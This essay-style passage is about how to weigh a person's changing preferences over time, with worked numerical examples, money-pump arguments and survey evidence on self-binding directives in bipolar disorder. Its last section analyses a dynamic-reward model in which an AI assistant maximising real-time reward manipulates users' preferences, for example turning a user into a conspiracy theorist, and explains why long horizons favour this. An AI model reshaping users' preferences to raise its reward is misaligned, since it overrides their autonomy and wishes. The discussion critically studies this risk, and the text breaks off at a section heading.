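Suppose the woman rates being her present self with both purchases at 10, the best combination, and being either self with neither at 0, the worst. If being her later self with the house seems as good to her as a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the later self's utility for the house is 7. The later self values the boat half as much, so its utility is 3.5, and the house wins by 10 to 9.5. If the woman had instead chosen 50 per cent, the later self's utilities would be 5 and 2.5, and the boat would win by 8.5 to 8.

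The choice therefore depends on how well she can imagine loving gardens more than boats. Pettigrew accepts that people may find it easier, on average, to imagine being their other selves than being other people. But he doubts that he could judge whether losing his job now would be worse than being a parent whose child loses their job. L. A. Paul argues that nobody can make such a judgment before becoming a parent.

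Another difficulty is that her two selves may make different empathetic comparisons, with the present one saying 50 per cent and the later one 70. Some economists thought this could not happen, because if the situations being ranked include everything that shapes a person's tastes, nothing is left to make two people rank them differently. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, calls this a mistake, because what causes a preference need not be part of what the preference is about. Age may explain why her two selves give different answers about the same two situations. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend the idea that such preferences make sense, but conclude that they are not a promising basis for comparing people's wellbeing.

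### Matching the best and worst outcomes

The zero-one rule doesn't require imagination. It sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, on the assumption that the selves' worst outcomes are equally bad and their best outcomes equally good. The present self then rates the boat at 0.6 and the house at 0.3, while the later self rates them at 0.4 and 0.8. The house has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0.

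If the later self begins to dream of a country estate that would score 10 on her original scale, the estate becomes her best outcome, and her ratings of the boat and the house fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The boat now wins by 0.8 to 0.7, although she feels the same as before about both purchases. Pettigrew gives an example in which a man called Michael keeps imagining worse and worse tortures, and each new one raises his utility for a lemon ice cream.

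Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, is more sceptical about cases like these. Simone is deciding whether to have a child and expects to be glad of her choice either way. Baumann argues that a degree of satisfaction, such as 0.78, is always relative to the range of options a person considers, and that the two women Simone might become would consider different ranges. Comparing their scores would be like calling one athlete better than another because she came second in the high jump and the other came third in a marathon. On this view, there may be no answer to what would be best for Simone.

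The argument succeeds against scores that depend on a person's range of options, but it does not rule out other ways to compare strength. When we say that dreaming of an estate did not change how much the woman wants the garden, we are already comparing her desire at two times without using the zero-one rule. Baumann also sets aside comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves as a different problem.

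### Values and differences that stay the same

We could look for two outcomes that the woman values as much at one time as at the other, instead of assuming that the extremes match. Jacob Ross proposed this method for comparing moral theories. Theories that disagree about torture and killing may still agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated, and two such outcomes would fix a common scale.

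Suppose the woman thinks that losing the inheritance would be equally bad for both selves, and that giving it to her sister would be equally good for both. Losing it scores 0 for each self, but the gift scores 4 for the present self and 2 for the later one. Doubling the later self's utilities makes the gift score 4 for both, and the house then scores higher, 11 to 10.

The problem is that an outcome includes everything she cares about. If her sister gets the money, the woman has neither a boat nor a garden. Her later self will miss the boat less and the garden more, so it would be a coincidence if the outcome had the same value for her at both times.

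Even chocolate ice cream doesn't provide a fixed point for comparing the strength of Aneri's preferences across times, though she may say after joining the police that she values it as much as ever. Suppose that before she joins, she thinks she is equally likely to work in the police or in conservation, and values those lives at 3 and 5. Ignoring the small value of the ice cream itself, a life in which she eats it is then worth 4 to her, the average of the two. Once she is in the police, she knows which job she has, and rates a life in which she eats ice cream at 10.

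Aneri presumably means that chocolate still beats vanilla by the same amount. We can use fixed intervals like this one instead of fixed points. Suppose keeping her piano adds 2 to the utility of any outcome for the woman with the inheritance, but only 1 for her later self on that self's original scale. If the piano will matter as much to her later as it does now, we should double the later self's utilities, which makes the house the better option again.

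This method fixes the unit but not the zero. That is enough to compare the boat and the house, because adding 10 to all the later self's utilities would raise both totals equally. But Aneri's police self exists only if she joins, so the choice of zero can change which option ranks higher. If we subtract 4 from all the police self's utilities, the differences between them stay the same, but with equal weights the police average falls from 6.5 to 4.5, below conservation's 5.

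We could also fix the zero by matching the point at which each self neither likes nor dislikes her life, as Bykvist's attitude matrix does. This would help Aneri if she could find that point, which is harder to do for a whole life than for a piano.

### Matching intervals

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change over time with a difference the person can already recognise. The woman asks how much less she will value the boat, and finds two outcomes that are that far apart for her now. She then does the same for the house:

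- The boat will lose as much value as the present gap between the boat and the house, which is 3. Her later self's utility for the boat is therefore 6 − 3 = 3.
- The house will gain as much value as the present gap between having both and having only the boat, which is 4. Her later self's utility for the house is therefore 3 + 4 = 7.

The house wins 10 to 9. These two judgments fix the zero and the unit of the later self's scale, so the method would also work for Aneri. Pettigrew considers it reasonable to ask for such judgments, because people make them by comparing differences rather than by sensing the absolute strength of a desire.

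But one of the differences in each comparison is between two selves, so someone who doubts that we can compare strength across selves will doubt these judgments too. Pettigrew's method turns a few such comparisons into a complete scale, but it doesn't show that we can make them accurately. Paul's objection also applies, since a person who cannot imagine being a parent cannot say how much more she would come to value it.

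A small error could also change the result. If the house will gain only 3, the two purchases tie at 9. The woman can check her first two judgments by also judging whether having both will be worth more or less to her later than now. The first two imply that it will be worth 9 later, 1 less than now. If she expects it to be worth more, at least one of her judgments is wrong, though the check does not show which.

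### Is it easier within one life?

People often compare their past selves with their present ones. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, gives the example of someone who says she enjoys playing the piano more than she did as a teenager. People also compare their possible future selves when they save money, go into therapy or try to quit smoking. These comparisons could be mistaken, but if they were meaningless, much ordinary planning would make no sense.

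The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* likens choosing for future selves to dividing resources between people, because in both cases the minds are inaccessible to one another. The comparison is imperfect because the woman at seventy can remember wanting the boat, whereas nobody can remember being someone else. But she has to decide before she has those memories. She also keeps the same body, so if she has always slept badly before something she wanted very much, a sleepless night may be better evidence of how strongly she wants something than it would be for a stranger. This evidence gets weaker as her body and habits change.

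Gradual change also makes comparison easier. Pivato shows how to join accurate comparisons between similar minds into comparisons between very different ones, provided the local comparisons are consistent. The woman at seventy could compare herself with the woman at sixty-nine, who could compare herself with the woman at sixty-eight, and so on. But the errors can add up. If each of fifty yearly comparisons overstated the later self's unit by 2 per cent, the total error would be a factor of about 2.7, more than enough to reverse the choice between the boat and the house. If the errors went in both directions at random, the total would typically be only about 15 per cent.

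### Unreliable memories and shifting scales

Most of the evidence on comparing one's own past and present comes from surveys of life satisfaction, which is not strength of preference but raises the same problem of scale. In *Why you should measure subjective changes*, Kaiser and Prati (2025) report that 37 per cent of British respondents whose rating had not changed over a year said they felt better or worse. They also compared the differences between successive ratings with people's direct answers about how their satisfaction had changed. Events such as losing a job or having a child explained four to twelve times as much of the variation in the direct answers as in the differences between ratings.

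This is encouraging for matching intervals, which also relies on direct judgments of change. But the comparisons covered about a year or less, not half a lifetime. Respondents may also have reasoned that they must feel worse because they had lost their jobs, without remembering how they felt before.

Memory can also be biased. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *Research reveals ‘deep asymmetry’ in life satisfaction recall* (2022) describes a study by Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik of more than 60,000 adults in four countries. People tended to understate their past happiness and overstate how much their lives had improved. If people also understate their past desires, the woman at seventy will underestimate how much she once wanted to sail.

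Someone who rated her life a 7 ten years ago and now rates that same time a 5 may remember it accurately but use the scale differently. According to *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing*, a shift in the scale can distort ratings made before and after an event, faulty recall can distort ratings made in retrospect, and there is no gold standard to check them against. Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, found that unemployment and widowhood appear to have particularly strong effects on how people use the scale. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, used long interviews to examine the usual assumptions behind such ratings, including that one person's ratings are comparable over time.

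People also care about which preferences they have, and can change their minds about which ones are good to have (Voorhoeve 2006, *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*). At seventy, the woman may think her passion for boats was childish. That could lead her to understate its strength, although a childish desire can be very strong.

Over short periods and ordinary changes, it therefore seems easier to compare the strength of one person's preferences at different times than to compare the strength of different people's preferences. This advantage shrinks when decades or a conversion separate the two selves, which is also when the rules for combining preferences disagree most.

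### Working with part of a scale

A rough comparison may still be enough. Pivato recalls Amartya Sen's question of whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer it without an exact scale. Sen considers every plausible way of scaling people's utilities, and ranks one option above another only if it is better under all of them.

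Suppose the woman is sure only that her later self's utilities should be multiplied by a number between 2 and 4. The house scores higher than the boat throughout that range, so she should buy the house. If the range is 1 to 3, she cannot rank the two purchases. But she can still reject a faster boat that her present self rates at 6.5 and her later self at 0. Its total is 6.5 whatever the multiplier, while the ordinary boat scores at least 8 throughout the range, even though her present self slightly prefers the faster one.

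Bykvist's diagonalism requires less information than averaging does, because we need to know only which of two attitudes is stronger, not by how much. If a person likes one period and dislikes the other, we don't have to compare strengths at all. If she likes both, someone has to compare them, and she can't do it herself if she can neither foresee adulthood nor remember childhood. To apply a rule that protects the worst-off self, we likewise need to know only which self is worst off.

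Weighting by intensity and duration needs a common unit, as does Hare's requirement when two later cravings compete for one cigarette. Several other rules do not compare strength across times at all. Applied to the boat and the house, they give these results:

- If present preferences decide, she should buy the boat.
- If each self has one vote, the result is a tie. The Borda count also gives a tie with only these two options, although with more options it uses the rankings as rough evidence of strength.
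- If only duration counts, the self that lasts longer wins.
- If we set aside preferences that she holds only on condition that she keeps them, her present wish for a boat in old age may drop out. Her wish to sail now remains, and so does the conflict over the money.

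## Preferences that keep reversing as a test of the rules

Most of the conflicts so far involve a single change of mind, so we can say that the late convert's atheism is in her past, or that Parfit gave up poetry long ago. We can't say this about someone who will soon want the old thing again. Her past preference is also a future one, so a rule that respects future preferences and ignores past ones can't ignore it. She also has no final verdict that we could defer to.

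### Three kinds of reversal

A record of someone's choices can show the same back-and-forth for different reasons. She may have a taste that varies with circumstances, like wanting an apple after a week of oranges. She may have steady plans but lapse when temptation is near. In an example from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), someone plans to stream one episode of a show during a coffee break, but prefers to watch another once the first is over. Or what she wants for its own sake may really alternate, with no change in her circumstances or information to explain it.

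One way to tell these cases apart is to ask each person repeatedly about the same distant date. The fruit-eater will always say that next June she will want whichever fruit she has not just been eating. The viewer will probably say that she wants to stop at one episode during her coffee breaks next June, even as she starts a second one today. A person whose preference really alternates will change her answer about June from one phase to the next.

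Only the last kind is a hard case for aggregation. The fruit-eater has a single stable preference. The viewer has the same preference before the break, after it and about every other break, and wants something different for only a few minutes. Some rules could still favour the second episode. A rule that follows present preferences does so while the urge lasts, and one that weights preferences by intensity times duration could do so if the urge is strong enough. But she already knows what she wants on the whole, and her main problem is how to do it. The boundary is not sharp, since an urge that comes every evening and stays until midnight is harder to call a lapse.

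### City weeks and country weeks

Suppose a woman's preferences follow a three-week cycle. For two weeks she prefers the city, and each week she spends there is worth 5 to her. In the third week she prefers the country, and a week there is worth 12. A week in the place she likes less at the time is always worth 0. She is equally well informed and clear-headed throughout, and she has been through enough cycles to know what is coming. We also assume that the 5 and the 12 are on the same scale.

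If she has to choose one home and stay in it, the rules give these results for each cycle:

| Rule | City | Country | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now-for-now preferences only, added up | 10 | 12 | Country |
| Present preferences, asked in a city week | 5 | 0 | City |
| Present preferences, asked in a country week | 0 | 12 | Country |
| Intensity × duration | 5 × 2 = 10 | 12 × 1 = 12 | Country |
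| Intensity alone | 5 | 12 | Country |
| Duration alone | 2 | 1 | City |
| Average utility, all weeks weighted equally | 3.3 | 4 | Country |
| One vote for each week | 2 | 1 | City |
| One vote for each phase | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Zero-one scaling, all weeks counted equally | 2 | 1 | City |
| Setting aside conditional preferences | – | – | None without another rule |

Apart from the present-preference rule, the rules that use the strength of her preferences choose the country, while those that ignore it choose the city or produce a tie. Zero-one scaling falls in the second group because it removes the difference between the 5 and the 12.

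The country wins only because she wants it more than twice as strongly as she wants the city. If the true figure is 10 rather than 12, the two homes tie. She is better placed to check this than Nagel's person is, because she goes through both phases about seventeen times a year. She can compare how much trouble she takes to reach each place while she still remembers the last phase clearly.

The tie between phases is easily broken too. After ten full cycles the vote is tied ten to ten, but one more city phase gives the city an eleven to ten majority, which hardly seems a reason to live there. A rule that protects her worst-off week also produces a tie, because either home leaves at least one week at 0.

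The 12 in the first row is the sum of her ratings of separate weeks. Adding ratings this way is closer to Hare's requirement than to Bykvist's diagonalism.

Under Pettigrew's averaging rule, she should choose the country when every week counts equally, but he allows a person to give her present self extra weight. The city scores higher if the city phase gets more than 12/17 of the weight (about 71 per cent). Suppose she always gives the current phase 75 per cent. In a city week, the city scores 3.75 and the country 3, so she should choose the city. In a country week, the country scores 9 and the city 1.25. Her considered choice then alternates with her preferences, so averaging has not resolved the conflict.

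### When she can keep moving

She could also move house whenever her preference changes. She would then have what she wants every week, which is worth 5 + 5 + 12 = 22 per cycle, but she would have to move twice. If each move subtracts 4 from that value, the total is 14, which is better than staying in the country, but if each subtracts 6, the total is 10, which is worse. The two options are equal when each move subtracts 5.

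But if each phase decides for itself, she will keep moving even at a cost of 6. She gains 12 by moving in her country week and 10 by moving back for the next two city weeks, so both moves look worthwhile when she makes them. But when she returns to the city, she doesn't count the further 6 it will cost to get back to the country, which means the return costs 12 in all and gains her only 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem, in which a series of decisions serves a person's ongoing concerns very badly.

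The total of 22 also assumes that she cares only about where she is living at the time. A preference that really alternates usually covers other times too. In a city week, she may want to spend the coming country week in the city as well, just as her answer about next June depends on the phase she is in.

Suppose the value she gets each week depends equally on where she lives in all three weeks of the cycle. If she stays in one place, the scores are still 10 for the city and 12 for the country. If she keeps moving, each city week is worth two-thirds of 5 and the country week a third of 12, for a total of about 10.7. Staying in the country is now better even if moving is free.

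Taking turns is therefore a good solution for someone who has only now-for-now preferences, but a much worse one for someone who alternates between ideals. If a man believes for two weeks out of three that nobody should eat meat, and in the third week thinks this is sentimental nonsense, eating steak every third week will not satisfy the ideal he holds in the other two. The case is easier once we leave out conditional preferences. If in each phase she wants her favourite place for later weeks only if she still prefers it then, the only reason not to move is the cost.

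### Three places and a majority cycle

With three options, voting may fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose the woman is choosing a flat for her retirement, which is many years away, and that her preferences now go through three phases of equal length:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | City | Country | Coast |
| Phase 2 | Country | Coast | City |
| Phase 3 | Coast | City | Country |

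Phases 1 and 3 put the city above the country. Phases 1 and 2 put the country above the coast. Phases 2 and 3 put the coast above the city. Each place loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so majority voting ranks them in a circle. If we hold two votes in sequence, the order decides the result. The coast wins if the first vote is between the city and the country, because the city wins that vote and then loses to the coast. The city wins if the first vote is between the country and the coast, because the country wins that vote and then loses to the city.

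The Borda count gives each place 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, so all three tie. This answer is at least coherent, because she can pick any of them and stick with it. Giving more weight to longer phases doesn't break the tie, since the phases are equally long, and only the strength of her preferences could.

A trader could make money out of her. She owns the flat in the city. In phase 2 the city is her last choice and the country her first, so she pays the trader £100 to swap her flat for one in the country. In phase 3 the country is her last choice, and she pays another £100 to swap that flat for one on the coast. When phase 1 comes round again, she pays £100 to get the city flat back. She then owns the same flat as at the start and has £300 less.

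The trader's scheme looks like exploitation because each exchange undoes the one before it without her having lived in the flat. If she moved in after each exchange, she would spend every phase in her favourite place, and £300 might be a fair price for that. The woman who pays 4 a move to follow her city and country phases is also buying something she wants.

### Does being exploitable make her irrational?

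Many economists think it does, and Ahmed used this idea against Parfit's reasons for discounting. Someone can be exploitable even if her tastes never change. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that a person cannot be exploited if her rate of discounting between two later dates stays the same as those dates approach, and Pettigrew proves that anyone whose rate changes can be.

His proof is easy to follow with numbers. On Monday a woman values chocolate on Sunday at 90 per cent of chocolate on Saturday, but by Friday she will value it at only 50 per cent. Someone offers her these plans:

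| | Bars on Saturday | Bars on Sunday | Value on Monday | Value on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| Plan 2 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Plan 3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.40 |

On Monday she can have plan 1 or plan 2, and she takes plan 2. On Friday she can keep plan 2 or switch to plan 3, and she switches. She ends up with less chocolate on both days than she would have had under plan 1.

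Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes such people irrational. He has to, because his own rule can also make a person's choices reverse. In his example, a friend offers him a spare ticket to one of two musicals on the same evening. In the morning he prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little for that ticket, although he could have *In the Heights* for nothing. In the afternoon his preference changes and he pays to swap, so he has paid twice to end up with the ticket that was free.

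He argues that it is irrational to choose something certain to leave you worse off than an alternative, but that having a set of preferences is not such a choice. His preferences would lead him to pay twice only if somebody made him this particular pair of offers, which he has no reason to expect. Other preferences would not have served him better in every situation either. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved his money here. But if he could have chosen only once, in the morning, he would have taken a ticket that his actual morning self did not want.

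Pettigrew then compares this case with inconsistent beliefs. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that Andi is less than five feet tall but only 40 per cent sure that Andi is less than six feet tall. She would pay £9 for a bet that wins £10 if Andi is under five feet, and accept £4 for a bet on which she owes £10 if Andi is under six feet. She loses at least £5 whatever Andi's height. Pettigrew thinks we can show that something is wrong with her beliefs, because some consistent set of beliefs would do better on average across all the bets she might face, however tall Andi is. But that calculation uses one fixed scale of utility for every bet. When a person's preferences change, she has different scales in the morning and the afternoon, and we have no basis for choosing between them.

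Pettigrew argues that paying twice reveals no new inconsistency, because we already knew that the person's morning and afternoon preferences were opposite. The trader's profit does not show whether it is irrational to have opposite preferences at different times.

The first step is weaker for people whose preferences alternate regularly. The woman with the three-week cycle will keep meeting joining fees, cancellation charges and removal firms, so she has good reason to expect such offers. But Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that someone who knows what a trader will offer her next can decline. The theatre-goer who expects in the morning to change his mind can work out that he will see *In the Heights* whichever ticket he takes, so he should take the ticket for that show then, when it is free. The woman with the retirement flat can refuse every exchange until the last phase before she retires,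 and pay at most once.

If she looks ahead, she avoids the losses but still doesn't know which preference ought to win. Her retirement home will depend on which phase she is in when she retires, and the theatre-goer's morning preference gets no weight. He could pay his friend in the morning to make the *Hamilton* ticket final, but that would override his afternoon preference instead.

The rest of Pettigrew's argument seems right, and the moving costs support it. If each move costs 6, the woman gets 10 a cycle by following her phases and 12 by staying in the country. But in her city phase, she gets 10 − 6 = 4 by moving and nothing by staying. We can say that she should stay only if we add the phases together, and the rules differ on whether to do that. Paying twice for the theatre ticket is different because it is bad by the standards of both the morning and the afternoon.

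His defence does not extend to majority voting. If the woman adopts the majority's view as her own ranking, she prefers the city to the country, the country to the coast and the coast to the city, all at once. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) starts from cyclic preferences of this form, which violate expected utility theory. A trader could move her from the city flat to the coast, then to the country and back to the city in one afternoon, charging for each exchange, without waiting for her phases to change. She could not explain this by a change in her standards, because she uses the same cyclic ranking throughout. She might still save her money by foreseeing the trades, but she would have no best option among the three.

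### Asking people whose preferences alternate

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or depression, with periods of wellness between them. Someone who accepts treatment when she is well may refuse it during an episode and accept it again once she has recovered. While well, she can write a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, asking clinicians to overrule that refusal. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

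In late 2017, researchers surveyed the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK about planning ahead for illness. In *Why have I not been told about this?*, Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) reported the answers of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. The researchers asked whether it is a good idea for a person to ask others to respect her advance plan even if she no longer agrees with it when she is unwell. In response, 719 people (77 per cent) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 120 were neutral and 90 answered "probably no" or "definitely no".

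Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, then analysed what people wrote when the survey asked them why. They excluded answers that left it unclear whether the person had understood the idea, which left 565:

| View of self-binding | People | Says thinking is distorted when unwell | Says thinking when unwell can be valid |
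|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | 411 (89%) | 7 (2%) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | 8 (22%) | 5 (14%) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 26 (40%) |

About a third of these people had been through compulsory detention, so they knew from experience what it involved. The share was 36 per cent among those in favour and 25 per cent among those against.

The survey results are less representative than they look. Only 5.6 per cent of people on the mailing list completed the survey or its version for carers, and those already interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. Most respondents were white British, female and well educated. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement.

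The answers also partly measure trust and practical worries, not just views about which preferences should count. A person can think that her well self's wishes should prevail and still not trust the hospital to carry them out. Hindley and colleagues found that people who distrusted health professionals had less than half the odds of being interested in self-binding with a doctor's involvement. Gergel and colleagues found that about half of those against the idea raised practical worries, for instance that the document might be out of date.

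In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) followed one woman through the whole sequence. They believe theirs is the first case report of a directive in use. "Jessica" is in her fifties and has lived with bipolar disorder for decades. In 2021 she wrote a plan that included a request for hospital admission if she became severely manic. When asked what staff should do if she later contradicted the plan, she said they should follow it, because "that's me in my sane mind, making decisions for me when I'm unwell".

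When she began to relapse, she still endorsed the plan. As the mania got worse, she rejected it, arguing that she had been depressed when she made it and that her present wishes should decide. Her objection was plausible because the team had postponed a drafting meeting due to her low mood. But the document included a note recording her recovery and a psychiatrist's assessment that she was able to make the decisions in it. She was admitted compulsorily. Almost a year later, she again said that staff should follow what she wrote when well, and she chose to keep the self-binding part of her plan.

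The plan had limited influence on her treatment. Self-binding directives have no legal backing in England and Wales, so it served only as a request. Of the at least thirteen professionals she saw during the crisis, only two referred to it in planning her treatment. The researchers chose her case partly because she was willing to tell her story.

### Which rule their answers favour

The majority clearly reject letting present preferences decide, because a person in an episode would then be free to refuse treatment. They also reject counting, for each time, only what she wants at that time, unless we first exclude irrational preferences, as Hare does. Giving each phase one vote is no better, since an episode of mania would then count as much as the months of health before it.

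Nearly nine in ten of those in favour said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. This reason would still apply if someone was ill for most of the year or refused treatment very strongly. The answers therefore don't show support for duration, even though most people with the disorder presumably hope to be well for longer than they are ill. One respondent wrote of wanting to die only when depressed, and was plainly not thinking of adding up the intensity of such wishes.

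Their answers favour setting aside the preferences a person has while she is unable to make the decision, and going by those she has when she can, before applying any rule for combining preferences. Gergel and Owen (2015) built a model of self-binding around this ability, which doctors call decision-making capacity, in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*. In their model, a patient works with her clinician and with family or friends to describe in advance how others can tell that she has lost capacity. Other writers have proposed enforcing directives whether or not the person still has capacity, or because they express her long-term values. But Gergel and colleagues found that most respondents seemed to assume the directive would apply only once she had lost capacity.

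This also explains why the earlier document does not win merely by being earlier. If Jessica had signed a paper while manic telling her doctors to ignore any later request for medication, nobody would think it bound her when she recovered. Her team refused to let her complete the plan even while she was depressed. She still had basic capacity then, but her low mood seemed to limit the outcomes she could imagine.

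The survey's main weakness as evidence about the rules is that people presumably answered it when they were fairly well, so it mostly records the view people hold in one phase that their preferences in that phase should prevail. Jessica's approval after her recovery has the same weakness. A traditional defence of compulsory treatment, the "thank you" theory, holds that it can be justified if the patient regains capacity and then approves of it. But the man who takes Bricker's complacency pill would also be grateful afterwards. Jessica's case is stronger because she also asked for the treatment beforehand, and because there are reasons besides her gratitude to think that severe mania impairs judgment.

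None of this helps the woman with a city phase and a country phase, who reasons equally well in both. If she signed a directive in a city week telling her friends to keep her out of the country, they would have no reason to obey it under the majority's argument. She is more like a respondent who opposed self-binding and described being happy and productive when manic, and making important progress in life. The respondent did not want treatment for mania but expected a psychiatrist to press for it anyway. Someone who sees both states as valid has two sets of preferences to reconcile. Those who wrote that a person's wishes in a crisis are valid at the time were in effect letting the person's present preferences decide.

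## The rules written as objectives for an AI assistant

Someone could give an AI assistant the sort of instruction that Jessica gave her clinicians. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both requests, so its developers have to choose a rule for combining her preferences or accept whichever rule the training method happens to reward.

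An assistant can also change what Alice wants. If its training rewards it for keeping her satisfied, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. She would then end up content with fast food, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

Earlier writers had noticed this danger, but Carroll and colleagues framed the question so that we can write different rules as objectives and work out what an assistant would do under each.

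### The dynamic-reward model

Researchers usually model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score over a number of steps, called the horizon.

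A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds a person who can change. It has five parts:

- a set of states of the world
- a set of cognitive states that the person can be in, each written θ
- a set of actions for the AI system
- a transition rule, which gives the probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action
- a reward function for each cognitive state, which scores any step from that state's point of view.

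The transition rule lets the assistant's actions change the person. The reward functions work like the rows of an attitude matrix, because a person in one cognitive state can score what happens while she is in another. Some rows may belong to cognitive states she never enters, so the model covers changes across possible lives as well as across time.

Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from her at that moment. Besides her preferences, such techniques pick up other parts of her cognitive state, including her moods, false beliefs and lapses. Some changes in "reward" in the model may therefore be only changes in her information or appetite.

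They call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him in his ordinary state or returns him to it. The two Bobs score each step as follows:

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows theories |
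|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the assistant never to show him this material, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while conspiracist Bob wants the assistant always to show it to him. No policy is best for both, so the case is ambiguous.

### Eight objectives

Let r(t, θ) be the score that cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. The person is in state θₜ at step t, θ₀ at the start and θ_H at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the last column gives the nearest rule from philosophy:

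| Objective | What the assistant maximises (in expectation) | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ r(t, θₜ) | Add up now-for-now preferences |
| Final reward | Σₜ r(t, θ_H) | Defer to the last self |
| Initial reward | Σₜ r(t, θ₀) | Let present preferences decide |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the assistant does nothing) × r(t, θ) | None close |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ r(t, θₜ), using only policies that leave her cognitive states to develop as they would without the assistant | Now-for-now preferences, with a ban on influence |
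| Myopic reward | r(t, θₜ) for the current step alone | Present preferences about the present |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ r(t, θ*) for one chosen θ* | Ideal preferences, or a dictator |
| ParetoUD | No sum: a policy that every θ rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without lowering it for another | Pareto and Dominance |

Once a designer has chosen one of these objectives, the problem can again be written as an ordinary Markov decision process, provided that each state includes enough of the history. The formal model therefore does not determine which objective to choose.

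### Real-time reward and now-for-now preferences

Real-time reward adds up the diagonal of the matrix. If Bob starts in his ordinary state, the totals for him are:

| Horizon | Do nothing throughout | Show theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Ordinary Bob's −100 counts only at the first step, because by the second step he has become someone who scores the theories at 100. If the horizon is three steps or longer, the assistant does best by converting him.

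The sum resembles Hare's requirement of prudence, but that requirement concerns how a person should treat her own later preferences, while the assistant is a second party that can create them. The sum resembles diagonalism even less, because Bykvist applies diagonalism to periods of a life but not to whole lives. He could agree that Bob enjoys his conspiracist weeks more and still think they make Bob's life worse.

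Real-time reward can even override a preference that a person holds in every state. In another example, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 in her changed state, so she prefers inaction in both. Over three steps, inaction throughout earns 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because she scores both options higher in her changed state.

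In a similar conflict, Bykvist gave up Dominance, the principle of following the preference a person would have in either life. Carroll and colleagues instead think an assistant should respect the person's autonomy when all her reward functions agree. The two positions are compatible if Bykvist is describing what is good for her and Carroll and colleagues are describing what a helper may do. Even if a friend believes she would enjoy the changed life more, it may be wrong for the friend to change her against a wish she would never give up.

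Systems that recommend videos or posts come close to this objective when their designers train them to maximise clicks over a long period, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. The user may want different things by the hundredth video than at the first, and the training counts both clicks equally.

### Why longer horizons can favour influence

Bob's case illustrates a more general result, Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues. The theorem applies when a person has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and a particular action by the assistant moves her permanently from the first state to the second. The long-run average reward per step she could have after the change, judged by her new standards, may be higher than the best she could have if the assistant never changed her, judged by her original standards. If so, then over a long enough horizon every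 policy that maximises real-time reward will change her.

The proof depends on the fact that the cost of changing her is paid once, while the gain comes at every later step. If the change costs 1,000 and then gains 1 per step, it pays after a little more than 1,000 steps. (The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, who reverts when the assistant stops, but the same arithmetic works for him.)

Planning over a short horizon does not reliably stop a system from influencing its users. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline scores well immediately but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead mostly chooses real news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also let a system discover ways of forming habits that a short-sighted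 one would miss.

Lengthening the horizon can also make influence score higher than inaction and then lower again within one case. In a constructed example, influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, and 1 less at each step after that, while inaction scores 1 at every step. Influence has the higher total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the lower total for all others. A designer would need to know these figures in advance to choose a safe horizon.

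### Initial reward and the unhappy poet

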